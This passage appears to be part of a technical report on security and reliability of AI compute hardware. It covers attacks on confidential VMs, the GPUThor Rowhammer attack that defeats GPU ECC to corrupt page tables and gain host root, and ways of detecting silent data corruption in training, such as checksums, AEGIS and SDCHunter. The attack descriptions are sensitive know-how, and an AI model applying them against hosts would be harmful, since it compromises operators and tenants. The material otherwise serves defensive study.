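Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products were never meant to stop someone with physical access. Intel acknowledged that its memory encryption provides neither integrity nor replay protection against such an attacker, and it didn't plan to list the problem as a vulnerability. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fixes. However, AMD has made exceptions, such as the updates it released in December 2025 for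 a different flaw that required physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that flaw outside the threat model.

The vendors' position is consistent with their published specifications, and inserting a device in a guarded data center is much harder than running a program. But confidential computing is supposed to guard against the provider's own staff, among others, and they can reach the sockets. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that DDRop requires only one brief visit, and that someone could also plant the device during shipping or under a government order. These products still protect customers against a careless or hacked provider, but offer considerably less protection against a dishonest one.

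Software-only attacks weaken the argument that only physical access is dangerous. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026, lets a malicious host read and write memory protected by SEV-SNP. The attack interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic during startup. AMD issued firmware updates. *Mior* (2026) describes a related method that redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the startup checks succeed even though the real protection tables have not been set up.

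Replay doesn't always require an interposer. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes research in which a malicious hypervisor makes the security processor ignore recent changes that are still in the CPU's caches. The security processor then copies the old contents of a page of the victim's memory, and the changes are lost.

Confidential virtual machines also remain open to side channels. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) discusses a study in which a malicious host inferred private data from cache behavior and timing. Intel and AMD both advise programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Matrix multiplication mostly avoids them, because it reads the same addresses whatever the numbers are. But language models also look up each token in a table, and mixture-of-experts models choose which weights to use for each token. Both steps read addresses that depend on the text, so developers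 would have to redesign these steps, usually by reading more data than the calculation needs.

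## Error-correcting memory and its limits

Most of the GPU attacks described so far worked only with ECC switched off. When ECC is on, the memory system repairs any single flipped bit in a protected block before a program can use it, and earlier GPU attacks rarely flipped two bits in the same block. GPUThor, an attack disclosed in August 2026, flips so many bits that some blocks contain more than one error. The effect of these errors depends on how the error-correcting code works.

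### A code small enough to run by hand

The extended Hamming code is the textbook example of SECDED. Its smallest useful version protects four data bits with four check bits. In positions numbered 1 to 8, the data bits occupy 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits occupy the rest. Each check bit belongs to a group of positions and is set so that the group contains an even number of 1s.

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
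|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 8 | All eight |

Each data bit's position is the sum of the numbers of the parity groups it belongs to. The bit at position 5, for example, belongs to groups 1 and 4. If it flips, each of those groups ends up with an odd number of 1s, and adding the group numbers gives 5.

Suppose a program stores 1011. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold 1 and position 5 holds 0. Group 1 has two 1s, so check bit 1 is 0. Group 2 has three, so check bit 2 is 1. Group 4 has two, so check bit 4 is 0. The seven bits now contain four 1s, so check bit 8 is 0 and the stored word is 0110 0110.

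When the program reads the word back, the decoder counts the 1s again:

| Flipped positions | Word read | Odd groups among 1, 2 and 4 | Their sum | 1s in the whole word | Decoder's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110 0110 | None | 0 | Even | Accepts the word |
| 5 | 0110 1110 | 1 and 4 | 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 back |
| 5 and 6 | 0110 1010 | 1 and 2 | 3 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error |
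| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110 1000 | 4 | 4 | Odd | Flips position 4 |

A single flip always makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even while some of the groups are odd, so the decoder reports an error it can't repair. Without check bit 8, the decoder would have used the sum and flipped the bit at position 3, leaving three errors instead of two.

Three flips make the total odd again, so they look like a single flip. The decoder flips position 4 and gets 0111 1000, a valid word that stands for 1100 instead of 1011. Every check now passes, and the hardware records a successful correction. Valid words can differ in as few as four positions, so three flips can leave the word one flip away from a different valid word.

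### From 4 data bits to 64

Doubling memory to protect it would be too expensive, but larger blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. With *r* position checks, the decoder can identify 2ʳ − 1 positions. A block of 64 data bits needs seven position checks, which can identify 127 positions, more than the 71 that the data and position-check bits occupy. Six checks would cover only 63. The check on the whole word brings the total to 8 check bits, an overhead of 12.5 percent.

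The larger code catches some triple flips because the sum can point to a position that doesn't exist, such as 100. Of the 59,640 ways to flip three of the 72 bits, 45,304, or 76 percent, lead to a wrong repair when the positions are filled in order, and the decoder reports the rest. Other arrangements of the check bits lower that share but can't bring it to zero.

### Inside the memory chip and outside it

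On-die ECC works inside the DRAM chip, which repairs a flipped bit before sending the data out. System-level ECC works in the GPU's memory controller, which adds check bits when it writes data and tests them when it reads the data back. It therefore also covers errors that occur as data moves between the chips. System-level ECC reports the errors it finds, whereas on-die ECC can hide errors from the operator.

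| GPUs | System-level ECC | On-die ECC |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 (GDDR6) | Optional, often off on rented cards | No |
| A100 (HBM2e) | On when shipped | Not a standard feature before HBM3 |
| H100 and later data-center GPUs (HBM3 and later) | On when shipped | Yes, always on |
| Newer cards with GDDR7 | Optional where the card supports it | Yes, always on |

According to the news site Mezha, on-die ECC in GDDR7 and HBM3 can't be switched off. Users can change the system-level ECC setting on many cards, but some GPUs don't allow it, according to NVIDIA's *Change ECC State*. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The provider used for the GPUThor tests didn't let customers switch it on.

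Providers have a reason to leave ECC off, since it slows the card and uses memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that ECC slowed machine learning inference on an A6000 GPU by up to 10 percent. The card also stores 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, which takes up 6.25 percent of memory, or about 3 GB on a 48 GB card. Some users who don't share their card accept the risk of leaving ECC off to avoid the slowdown and keep the memory. That makes sense if they are worried only about attackers, but it leaves their data exposed to accidental bit flips.

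### Why a detected error stops the job

In a detected uncorrectable error (DUE), the hardware detects that a block is wrong but cannot identify which bits to change. Stopping the program keeps the bad value out of its results but loses any unsaved data it had in GPU memory.

Whether other programs also stop depends on the GPU. On the A6000 and related GPUs, a DUE ends every program on the card, which is then unusable until someone resets it. If a data-center GPU from the A100 onward contains the error, other programs keep running and new ones can start without a reset, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. The GPU stops using the faulty page of memory, and at the next reset it replaces the damaged row with a spare.

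Containment does little for a large training run. The run is usually the only program on each of its GPUs, so there are no other programs to protect. One DUE can also stop thousands of GPUs, because the others can't finish a step without the affected GPU's share of the work.

Meta's Llama 3 paper attributes 72 unexpected interruptions during the training run to the GPUs' HBM3 memory and six to silent data corruption (SDC).

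16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

21.2 million ÷ 72 ≈ 295,000 GPU-hours per interruption

At that rate, GPU memory faults would stop a job on 10,000 GPUs about every 30 hours. The category may include memory faults other than DUEs, so the rate of DUEs alone could be lower. Correctable errors don't interrupt jobs, and operators seldom publish how many they see.

### The earlier attacks on server memory

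Attackers had defeated ECC in ordinary servers before anyone tried it on a GPU. ECCploit, which Lucian Cojocar and three colleagues published in 2019, used Rowhammer against DDR3 modules with ECC. ECC.fail did the same to DDR4 servers in 2025.

Both attacks exploited the extra time ECC takes to correct a bit. On those machines, a read that needs a correction is slightly slower, so an attacker can tell that a bit flipped even though the data comes back intact. Because ECC repairs each flip, the attacker can look for weak cells one at a time without crashing the machine. Once the attacker knows of three weak cells in the same block, flipping them together can get past the code.

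The method needs memory with enough weak cells that some blocks contain three. Until 2026, attacks on GPUs had exposed far too few weak cells for this, and NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC was sound for the attacks then known.

### How GPUThor gets more flips

Earlier GPU attacks activated decoy rows as often as aggressor rows. GPUThor activates aggressor rows more often than decoy rows, as Blacksmith did on DDR4, and gives each aggressor 6.6 times as many activations as GPUHammer did.

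Lin and colleagues tested four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, they hammered four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, then counted how many bit flips shared a 16-byte block. That block size is their best estimate of the unit that NVIDIA's code protects. The fourth column gives the number of double flips expected if the same number of flips had landed at random.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Expected by chance | Blocks with three flips |
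|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 | 0 |

The cards had 387 double flips and two triple flips between them. For *n* flips spread over *N* blocks, the expected number of pairs is about n²/2N. The four banks of the A5000 hold 16.8 million blocks and had 94,389 flips:

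94,389² ÷ (2 × 16,777,216) ≈ 266

The counts are close to what chance would predict on all four cards, so weak cells apparently don't cluster much. Double flips therefore grow with the square of the total number of flips. At 1,000 flips per gigabyte, roughly what GDDRHammer achieved, the same formula gives one double flip per 134 GB, or about one for every three A6000 cards. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, it gives nearly 100 per gigabyte. ECC held up against the earlier attacks because their flips were too sparse to produce many double flips, which was no longer true once an attack produced about a hundred times as many flips.

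### Hammering with ECC on

The team could enable ECC only on the A6000, the one card in its own laboratory. In the first published result, reported in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), one day of hammering a single bank caused 11 DUEs and one SDC. The later version of the paper covers four banks and reports 94 DUEs, about one per hour of hammering, and still only one SDC. The team estimates one DUE every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000.

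The 94 DUEs exceed the 53 double flips found on the same card with ECC off, probably because the bits stored in the rows affect which cells flip, and the tests with ECC on spent longer on each pattern of bits. Those tests took about a day for each pattern, while the tests with ECC off divided each day among four patterns.

The 387 double flips were counted with ECC off, and only the A6000 was attacked with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly says that the flips occurred with ECC on and that attacks on all four cards took control of the host with it on.

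NVIDIA doesn't publish its code, so the researchers inferred it from the errors. They concluded that each 32 bytes of data has two separate one-byte SECDED codes, each protecting 16 bytes. That can't be quite right, because one byte holds only eight check bits. Protecting 128 data bits takes eight position checks and one check on the whole word, and no other SECDED design needs fewer than nine check bits. Either the code misses some double flips, or the two check bytes work together. The only silent error the team found was a triple flip, which the hardware treated as a single error and "corrected" by flipping a fourth bit, as in the small example.

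An attacker can use DUEs alone for denial of service on a GPU. If repairs take 0.3 hours on average, as earlier research on GPU clusters found, one DUE per hour of hammering would keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. Each DUE also uses up a spare row, and a bank has only eight. The A6000 ran out within 18 hours and was then marked as eligible for replacement. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a new card under warranty.

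Detecting an uncorrectable error (a DUE) protects data less well on this card than it should. The decoder tries to repair the data even when it has found an uncorrectable error, so the blocks ended up with between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about 5 on average. Programs on the GPU can keep running for about 10 milliseconds and use the corrupted data before the driver stops them. An ordinary training job would normally lose anything it computed in that time, along with its other unsaved work, but an attacker can use the delay.

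### Taking control despite ECC

The team used these errors to corrupt GPU page tables, as GPUBreach had done with ECC off. The one SDC and 26 of the 94 DUEs changed bits suitable for this attack.

| Error used | Does the attacking program survive? | Control of the host with the IOMMU on? | With the IOMMU off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDC (three flips) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DUE (two flips) | No, it ends within about 10 milliseconds | Not demonstrated | Yes |

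With the IOMMU off, the DUE attack gave the attacker root access to the host in less than a millisecond, and that access persisted after the crash. Finding suitable cells without causing a crash took about four days, and the attack itself then took under two minutes. With ECC off, the search and attack together took about a minute on each of the four cards.

As on the servers, the attacker could detect when ECC corrected an error. A correction during a test program's run increased its running time from 4.5 to 7.6 milliseconds, and ordinary users can read the card's count of corrected errors.

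ECC still gives model weights some protection despite these results. An attack such as OneFlip needs one exact bit to change, and ECC would correct it. To change a weight silently, the attacker would need three weak cells in the same block, and the decoder would then flip a fourth bit that the attacker didn't choose. The A5000 had two such blocks in 256 MB, which suggests around 200 on the whole card, though two is a very small sample. Corrupting a page table is easier, since one usable error there gives the attacker access to all the weights.

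### NVIDIA's advice

The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026, and the company issued a security notice on 21 August. As summarized by OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing resources for research, the notice recommends that operators:

- switch on system-level ECC wherever the GPU supports it, but not rely on it alone
- switch on the IOMMU and check that it works
- use data-center products where security matters more
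- watch for ECC errors, unexpected resets and row replacements
- review which users share a GPU

A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the flaw is in the memory hardware. The advice to enable the IOMMU is well founded for the DUE attack, which needs it off, but weaker for the SDC attack, which gained control of the host with it on.

NVIDIA also states, according to CyberInsider (2026), that the same hammering patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. This only partly reassures A100 owners, because the team designed the patterns for GDDR6. Lin and colleagues argue that containment on the A100 and later GPUs wouldn't stop an attack based on triple flips, since those GPUs also rely on SECDED-level codes. However, nobody has publicly shown that they can cause triple flips on those GPUs, which the attack would require.

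Monitoring should work best during the search for weak cells. On the A6000, the most effective data pattern caused about 1,500 flips per hour with ECC off, so a similar search with ECC on should produce a clear rise in corrected errors. However, the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops. Row replacements reveal only DUEs. The attack itself takes two minutes and may cause very few errors, so an operator who misses the four days of preparation is unlikely to notice it.

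The team planned to publish its attack code on 15 November 2026. As of early December, no news report appears to have confirmed that it did.

### Preventing the flip

A stronger code would raise the number of flips an attacker needs. Chipkill, used in some servers, can repair all the errors from one failed memory chip. It would need more check bits and memory traffic on a GPU, where SECDED already reduces speed by up to 10 percent. Attackers have also increased the number of bits they can flip much faster than manufacturers have strengthened their codes.

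Refresh management (RFM) and per-row activation counting (PRAC) refresh threatened rows before a bit flips. Suppose a chip with PRAC refreshed a row's neighbors after every 4,000 activations of that row. Two aggressors on either side of a victim row could then be activated at most about 8,000 times in total between refreshes of the victim, just below the 8,500 or so activations that Hu and colleagues needed to flip a bit in GDDR6. GPUThor activates its aggressor about 110,000 times in one refresh period, which would trigger 27 of these extra refreshes.

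RFM takes fewer resources but is less exact. It counts activations only for a whole bank, so the chip must still identify which rows are in danger, and the protection depends on how well it tracks them.

Both defenses add overhead. Counters take up space on the chip, and extra refreshes take time away from normal reads and writes. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have yet to measure this overhead for most such defenses on GPUs. The extra refreshes also cause delays that other programs can observe, which creates a new side channel. A defense that only counts activations can still miss RowPress.

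Owners can't add PRAC to the memory chips already on their cards. Hardware that has PRAC still needs ECC, because counting activations doesn't protect against errors caused by radiation or worn-out cells.

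## Detecting wrong computation while training runs

Error-correcting code (ECC) and extra refreshes protect stored bits, but they can't stop a defective GPU from computing wrong results. To catch such errors, operators can test GPUs between jobs or check calculations while a job runs.

### Stress tests

A stress test runs calculations with known answers on an otherwise idle GPU. NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) is a suite of such tests. GPU-Burn, another example, repeatedly multiplies matrices.

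Estimates of how many defective GPUs these tests catch differ widely, even within ByteDance. Wan and colleagues report that EUD caught 70 percent in production, a figure that Lei and colleagues repeat. Zheng and colleagues found that stress tests missed more than 60 percent. Among GPUs the team had confirmed as defective, hardware diagnostic tools caught 30 percent and GPU-Burn 20 percent. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose a fault, caught 37.5 percent. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight faulty machines and caught only two. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a result that poor would occur about 1 percent of the time if the true rate were 70 percent.

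Lei and colleagues attribute the poor results to their earlier screening, which had already removed the defective GPUs that were easiest to detect. If a test removes 70 of 100 defective GPUs and engineers later repeat it on the other 30, it will catch a much smaller share of them.

The rate also depends on how many defective GPUs the engineers know about. A test that catches 12 has a recall of 71 percent if they know of 17, but 30 percent if a better method later raises the known total to 40. Wan and colleagues don't say how they counted, so either explanation could account for the gap.

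Rare faults are hard for any test of fixed length. If a calculation goes wrong with probability *p* each time, a test that repeats it *N* times catches the fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The rarest fault that Zheng and colleagues measured caused one error in 100 million replays, so repeating a test ten million times would give a 10 percent chance of detecting it. The chance is zero if the test never uses the kernel and input values that trigger the fault.

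Stress tests also take GPUs out of service for hours. In one case, EUD removed the engineers' limit on clock frequency, and the GPUs then ran more slowly in training.

Meta uses three tools to look for faulty hardware across its data centers. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers them all every 45 to 60 days, so a newly defective device would go three to four weeks on average before its next test. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which programs fail unusually often, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms testing-based methods by 41 percent. When Zheng and colleagues tried the same approach on GPUs, it caught only 17.5 percent of the defective ones. Most corruption in training never makes a program fail, so this approach often can't detect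 it.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks a calculation while it runs, using an identity that the correct result must satisfy. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced it for matrix operations in 1984.

Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. For a product AB, the sum of row *i* is

Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢₖbₖⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ (Σⱼ bₖⱼ)

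because the order of addition doesn't matter in exact arithmetic. Written for all the rows at once, this is

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side adds up each row of B first and then multiplies A by those sums, so it never uses the product being checked. For two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the multiplication takes 4,096³ steps and the check about 3 × 4,096², or 0.07 percent as many. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU also has to move the data.

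Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the expected row sums of the product are

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

The same method gives expected column sums. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying (4, 6) by B gives 62 and 72. Now a faulty circuit computes the lower-left entry as 47 instead of 43:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
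|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | **47** | 50 | **97** | 93 |
| Actual column sum | **66** | 72 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The row checksum shows that the error is in row 2, and the column checksum shows that it is in column 1. Both are too high by 4, so the software can subtract 4 from that entry and recover 43.

Errors in the same row can cancel, so if one entry is 4 too high and another is 4 too low, the row sum is still right, although the column sums reveal both errors. Using row and column sums to locate and repair an entry also assumes that only one is wrong. Real defects often corrupt many entries at once, so in training the checksum is more useful for detecting errors than for repairing them.

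### Why rounding causes false alarms

The identity is exact for whole numbers, but floating-point hardware rounds its results. Bfloat16 has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can hold only even numbers. Suppose the two entries in a row should both be 257. A healthy GPU stores each as 256, and the row adds up to 512. If the software computes the expected sum in higher precision, it gets 514, and the check reports a false error. Ignoring differences of 2 would stop the false alarm but also hide real errors of that size.

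The classical method sets the tolerance in proportion to K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the relative gap between neighboring numbers in the format. The theory behind it requires K × u to be at most 0.01. With K = 4,096:

FP32: 4,096 × 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.0005

bfloat16: 4,096 × 2⁻⁷ = 32

The condition holds easily in FP32 and fails by a factor of 3,200 in bfloat16. Ma and colleagues therefore switched to FP32 when they tried checksums on their 15 faulty machines. The checksums raised frequent alarms on one machine and almost none on the others.

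Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that those machines' faults lay outside the matrix-multiplication circuits. The change of format may also have mattered, because FP32 arithmetic can use different circuits from bfloat16. The machine that raised frequent alarms in FP32 had shown only one burst of errors in bfloat16.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set a tolerance for bfloat16 by measurement. On one healthy NVIDIA T4 GPU, Khosla ran 20,000 matrix multiplications and recorded the rounding difference in about 80 million rows. A statistical model of the largest differences then gave a tolerance that should produce one false alarm per million multiplications. With that tolerance, the check caught these single flips in the output:

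| Bit flipped | Flips caught |
|---|---|
| One of the four higher exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| One of the four lower exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| One of the four higher fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| One of the three lowest fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 76 percent of exponent flips, short of the 90 percent target Khosla set before collecting any data. A flip that shrinks a number almost to zero changes the row sum by at most the number's original size, which probably explains many of the misses. The check missed flips in the fraction bits most often, but those are also the least harmful to training.

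Khosla's first analysis missed some of the largest errors because comparing NaN with any tolerance returns "false", which the program wrongly treated as no error. A checksum therefore needs a separate test for results that aren't finite.

One false alarm per million multiplications is still too many for a large job. If each of 10,000 GPUs performed 1,000 multiplications per training step, the job would average ten false alarms per step and could not stop for each one.

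### AEGIS

AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues deployed at ByteDance, deals with this by treating an alarm only as a reason to look again. It works in five steps:

1. After a selected calculation, the GPU computes a small checksum or fingerprint.
2. If a checksum difference exceeds the current tolerance, AEGIS saves the data needed to repeat the suspicious part.
3. The check waits in a queue while training continues.
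4. When the GPU is idle, AEGIS repeats the suspicious part and compares the results bit by bit. For a fingerprint, it compares the two stored copies.
5. If they differ, AEGIS reports the GPU so that engineers can remove it and restart the job.

**Higher-precision checksums.** GPUs usually multiply bfloat16 matrices by adding the products in FP32 and rounding only the final sum to bfloat16. AEGIS computes its checksum from the FP32 sums, before that rounding. In the example above, it would add two entries of 257 and get the expected 514.

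The team tested this by adding errors the size of a typical FP32 checksum difference. FP32 checksums caught 98 percent of them and bfloat16 checksums caught none. The bfloat16 version caught every error only when the errors were 10,000 times larger. In production, too, only the FP32 version helped locate incidents. Checksums miss faults in the final rounding or in writing the result to memory, because those steps happen after the checksum.

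AEGIS also adjusts its tolerance during training. It doubles the tolerance after an alarm, for example, and lowers it again after a quiet period.

**A checksum for attention.** In attention, each row of a matrix P holds one token's softmax shares. The backward pass multiplies the transpose of P by the gradient of the attention output, dO, to get the gradient of the values, dV. Since each row of P adds up to 1, the columns of dV must have the same sums as the columns of dO:

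**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO

For example, let P have rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and let dO be the column (4, 8). Then dV is (6, 6), and dV and dO each add up to 12. If an error changes the second row of P to (0.25, 0.85), dV becomes (6, 6.8) and the sums no longer match. But if an error moves weight from one token to another and the row still adds up to 1, the check passes.

**Comparing values that training already recomputes.** Many jobs save memory by computing activations a second time in the backward pass. On healthy hardware with deterministic software, both results are identical to the last bit. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each result, made by combining all its numbers with exclusive-or, so that any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint. It needs a fingerprint only for the last operation in a recomputed chain, since an earlier error normally changes the final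 output too.

This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. It also covers operations that have no convenient checksum, such as normalization. It caught the memory fault that ECC had missed, because the flipped value made the second result differ from the first.

However, a fault that gives the same wrong answer twice produces matching fingerprints, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. This may be part of the reason every fault the team found was intermittent.

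**Verification in idle time.** Large jobs often split a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, and each stage spends some time waiting for its neighbors. AEGIS runs its checks in these gaps and reserves a short period at the end of each step for any unfinished checks. To check a multiplication by the model's weights, it usually saves only the most suspicious row of the input and the matching row of the output, since the weights are still in memory.

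In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, AEGIS slowed training by up to 2.6 percent when it checked every multiplication it covers. In production, the team checked only a sample of the multiplications, which cut the overhead to 0.86 percent.

AEGIS also compares checksum differences across GPUs that run the same operation on different data, and issues a warning if one GPU's difference is far larger than the others'. Of the 21 warnings, eleven came from GPUs that engineers confirmed as faulty, six from one GPU whose suspected fault nobody could reproduce, and three from the unstable warm-up phase of training. The paper gives no explanation for the remaining one.

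AEGIS detected all eight faulty machines over ten training runs on each, although none of its methods detected all eight on its own. The machines were in the test because they had already shown corruption, so the test can't measure how many defective GPUs AEGIS misses.

### Repeating more of the work

Other researchers have proposed running more of the calculations twice. TrainSDC, a system by Xia and colleagues, repeats only the calculation of attention's queries and keys, where their experiments found errors that were hard to see but did lasting damage. It compares the two results using fingerprints, one of which depends on each number's position, so that matching flips in two different numbers are less likely to cancel out.

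Elsewhere in the forward pass, TrainSDC measures how much each block changes the size of the activations and compares each GPU's result with the median of the others. If one GPU is an outlier, TrainSDC reruns the step. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients by a power of two so that a bit flip in the exponent is more likely to shrink a gradient than enlarge it. This limits the damage but doesn't detect the fault.

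The overhead was 1.65 to 6.76 percent on two language models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. All faults were simulated and temporary. The query and key check would miss a lasting defect that corrupted both calculations in the same way.

*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, describes a system that runs every operation twice. Like AEGIS, it uses the recomputation of activations as one of the two runs, and it fits much of the remaining work into idle GPU time. In tests on up to 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, it slowed training by 3 to 14 percent. On 10,000 GPUs, the same overhead would equal the work of 300 to 1,400 extra GPUs, which is a lot of computing to catch a fault that AEGIS found about once every eight days at that scale.

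### Watching the optimizer's updates

Altenbernd and colleagues check the effect of a step on the model instead of individual calculations. Their detector computes the typical size of Adam's weight update in each group of weights and records the largest, R. It then looks at how much R changed since the previous step, and at how much the gradient norm rose. It raises an alarm if

change in R > μ / (α × √(rise in gradient norm))

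where μ is the average change in R during warm-up and α sets the sensitivity. With the team's choice of α = 0.05, the rule works out as follows:

| Rise in gradient norm | Change in R needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change is large enough |
| 0.01 | 200 times the average |
| 1 | 20 times the average |
| 100 | 2 times the average |

An infinite or NaN gradient norm always triggers an alarm. The software then repeats the training step to check whether the alarm was justified and, if it was, replaces the bad update.

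Models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights ended with the same loss as fault-free runs, despite simulated faults about every 100 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1 percent or less. But the team used a single GPU and switched the faults off while repeating a step, whereas a defective GPU could make the same error again.

The detector is designed to ignore errors that barely change the update. That is sensible if the goal is a stable loss, but defective GPUs can go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues found that alarms based on the loss or gradient norm detected a quarter of their defective GPUs. An older method that checks the optimizer's running averages against calculated limits detected half.

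### Making training repeatable

A more thorough approach is to run the same training steps on different machines and compare the results. This only works if healthy machines produce identical results, and ordinarily they don't, because they can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In bfloat16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds to 256 after each addition, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

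Deterministic training fixes that order. Zheng and colleagues list three main sources of variation at ByteDance:

- Some GPU operations add numbers in whichever order they arrive.
- The communication library changes how it combines gradients when a network link slows down or fails.
- Running the job on fewer GPUs can change how the software divides and combines operations.

The company's software therefore fixes the choice of kernels, the order of additions and the pattern of communication. Data order and other random choices still vary during training, but the software can reproduce them for a replay. These settings are always on, because a replay with different settings might not trigger the fault. They changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent, partly because engineers could tell software bugs from hardware faults within a few replayed steps.

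### Tracing the fault to one GPU

SDCHunter, the diagnosis system that Zheng and colleagues built on deterministic training, starts a two-phase search when a job shows a symptom such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash.

In the first, SDCHunter restarts the job from a checkpoint and divides the GPUs into two halves that process the same data. Each half contains several groups of GPUs, each holding a complete copy of the model. SDCHunter computes short fingerprints, called hashes, of the data passed between stages and compares them across the halves. If the hashes from two corresponding groups differ and it isn't clear which group is wrong, SDCHunter adds a third copy on spare machines. Engineers remove the faulty group and resume the job, normally within an hour and after replaying fewer than 100 steps.

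In the second phase, SDCHunter replays the bad step offline on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, then compares the results layer by layer. The first value that differs identifies the operation and the GPU that produced it. Engineers confirm the defect by repeating that part of the workload many times, which usually takes less than another hour.

Searching in two phases saves time because detailed comparisons are so expensive:

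| Where SDCHunter compares results | Added running time | Time for a one-hour replay | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of GPUs | 4.3% | 1 hour 3 minutes | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 1 hour 22 minutes | The GPU and roughly which operation |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | 7 hours 50 minutes | The GPU, the operation and the wrong value |

Comparing results after every kernel can also change the timing enough to hide the fault.

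SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents in production. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100 percent of confirmed defective GPUs, but that figure excludes any defective GPU that neither SDCHunter nor another method found. Its detection rate for simulated faults is a fairer measure. It caught 91 percent of them, after three steps on average. SDCHunter also can't help unless someone notices a symptom. Most AEGIS incidents caused no visible failure, and many of those would probably never have prompted engineers to search.

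ByteRobust, described by Wan and colleagues, is an earlier ByteDance system that also uses replay. After a NaN, it runs hardware and network tests, then has every machine train a small reference model for one step on fixed data and compares the outputs. If these tests find nothing, it restarts the job and, if the problem persists, undoes recent software changes. If that also fails, it replays the job on groups of machines.

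Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. ByteRobust first forms six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. It then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine. This time the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, and machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups.

The method finds the faulty machine in two rounds only if the fault appears in both. If the fault appears in one replay out of ten, a pair of rounds succeeds one time in a hundred. The replay also uses a model with fewer layers, which may no longer trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this kind of search for a defect that visibly changes the loss once in 10,000 steps would use almost as much computing as three complete training runs.

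Meta uses a binary search, which repeatedly divides the suspected machines into smaller groups and tests those groups. For 2,048 machines, this takes about 11 rounds if each round halves the number of machines still suspected. Meta also describes a design in which spare "shadow" machines repeat randomly chosen training steps and compare their results with those of the main job. This could find a fault before any symptom appears, but it requires extra machines and major changes to the training software.

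### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can detect | Time to detection | Cost to training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor diagnostics | Faults triggered by the test's own calculations | Until the next test | Hours offline | Caught 25 to 70% of defective GPUs in three ByteDance studies |
| Fleetscanner | Faults triggered by its tests | Up to 60 days | Runs during maintenance | In use at Meta |
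| Ripple | Faults triggered by its short tests | Days | Shares machines with normal work | In use at Meta |
| AEGIS | Errors in most major calculations, if sampled | Usually the same step | 0.86% | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours |
| TrainSDC | Query and key errors, large errors elsewhere in the forward pass | Same step | 1.65 to 6.76% | Simulated faults in two small models |
| SpareTrain | Differences between two runs of any operation | When the second run finishes | 3 to 14% | Tests on up to 32 GPUs |
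| Update-size detector | Errors that enlarge weight updates | Same step | About 1% | Simulated faults on one GPU |
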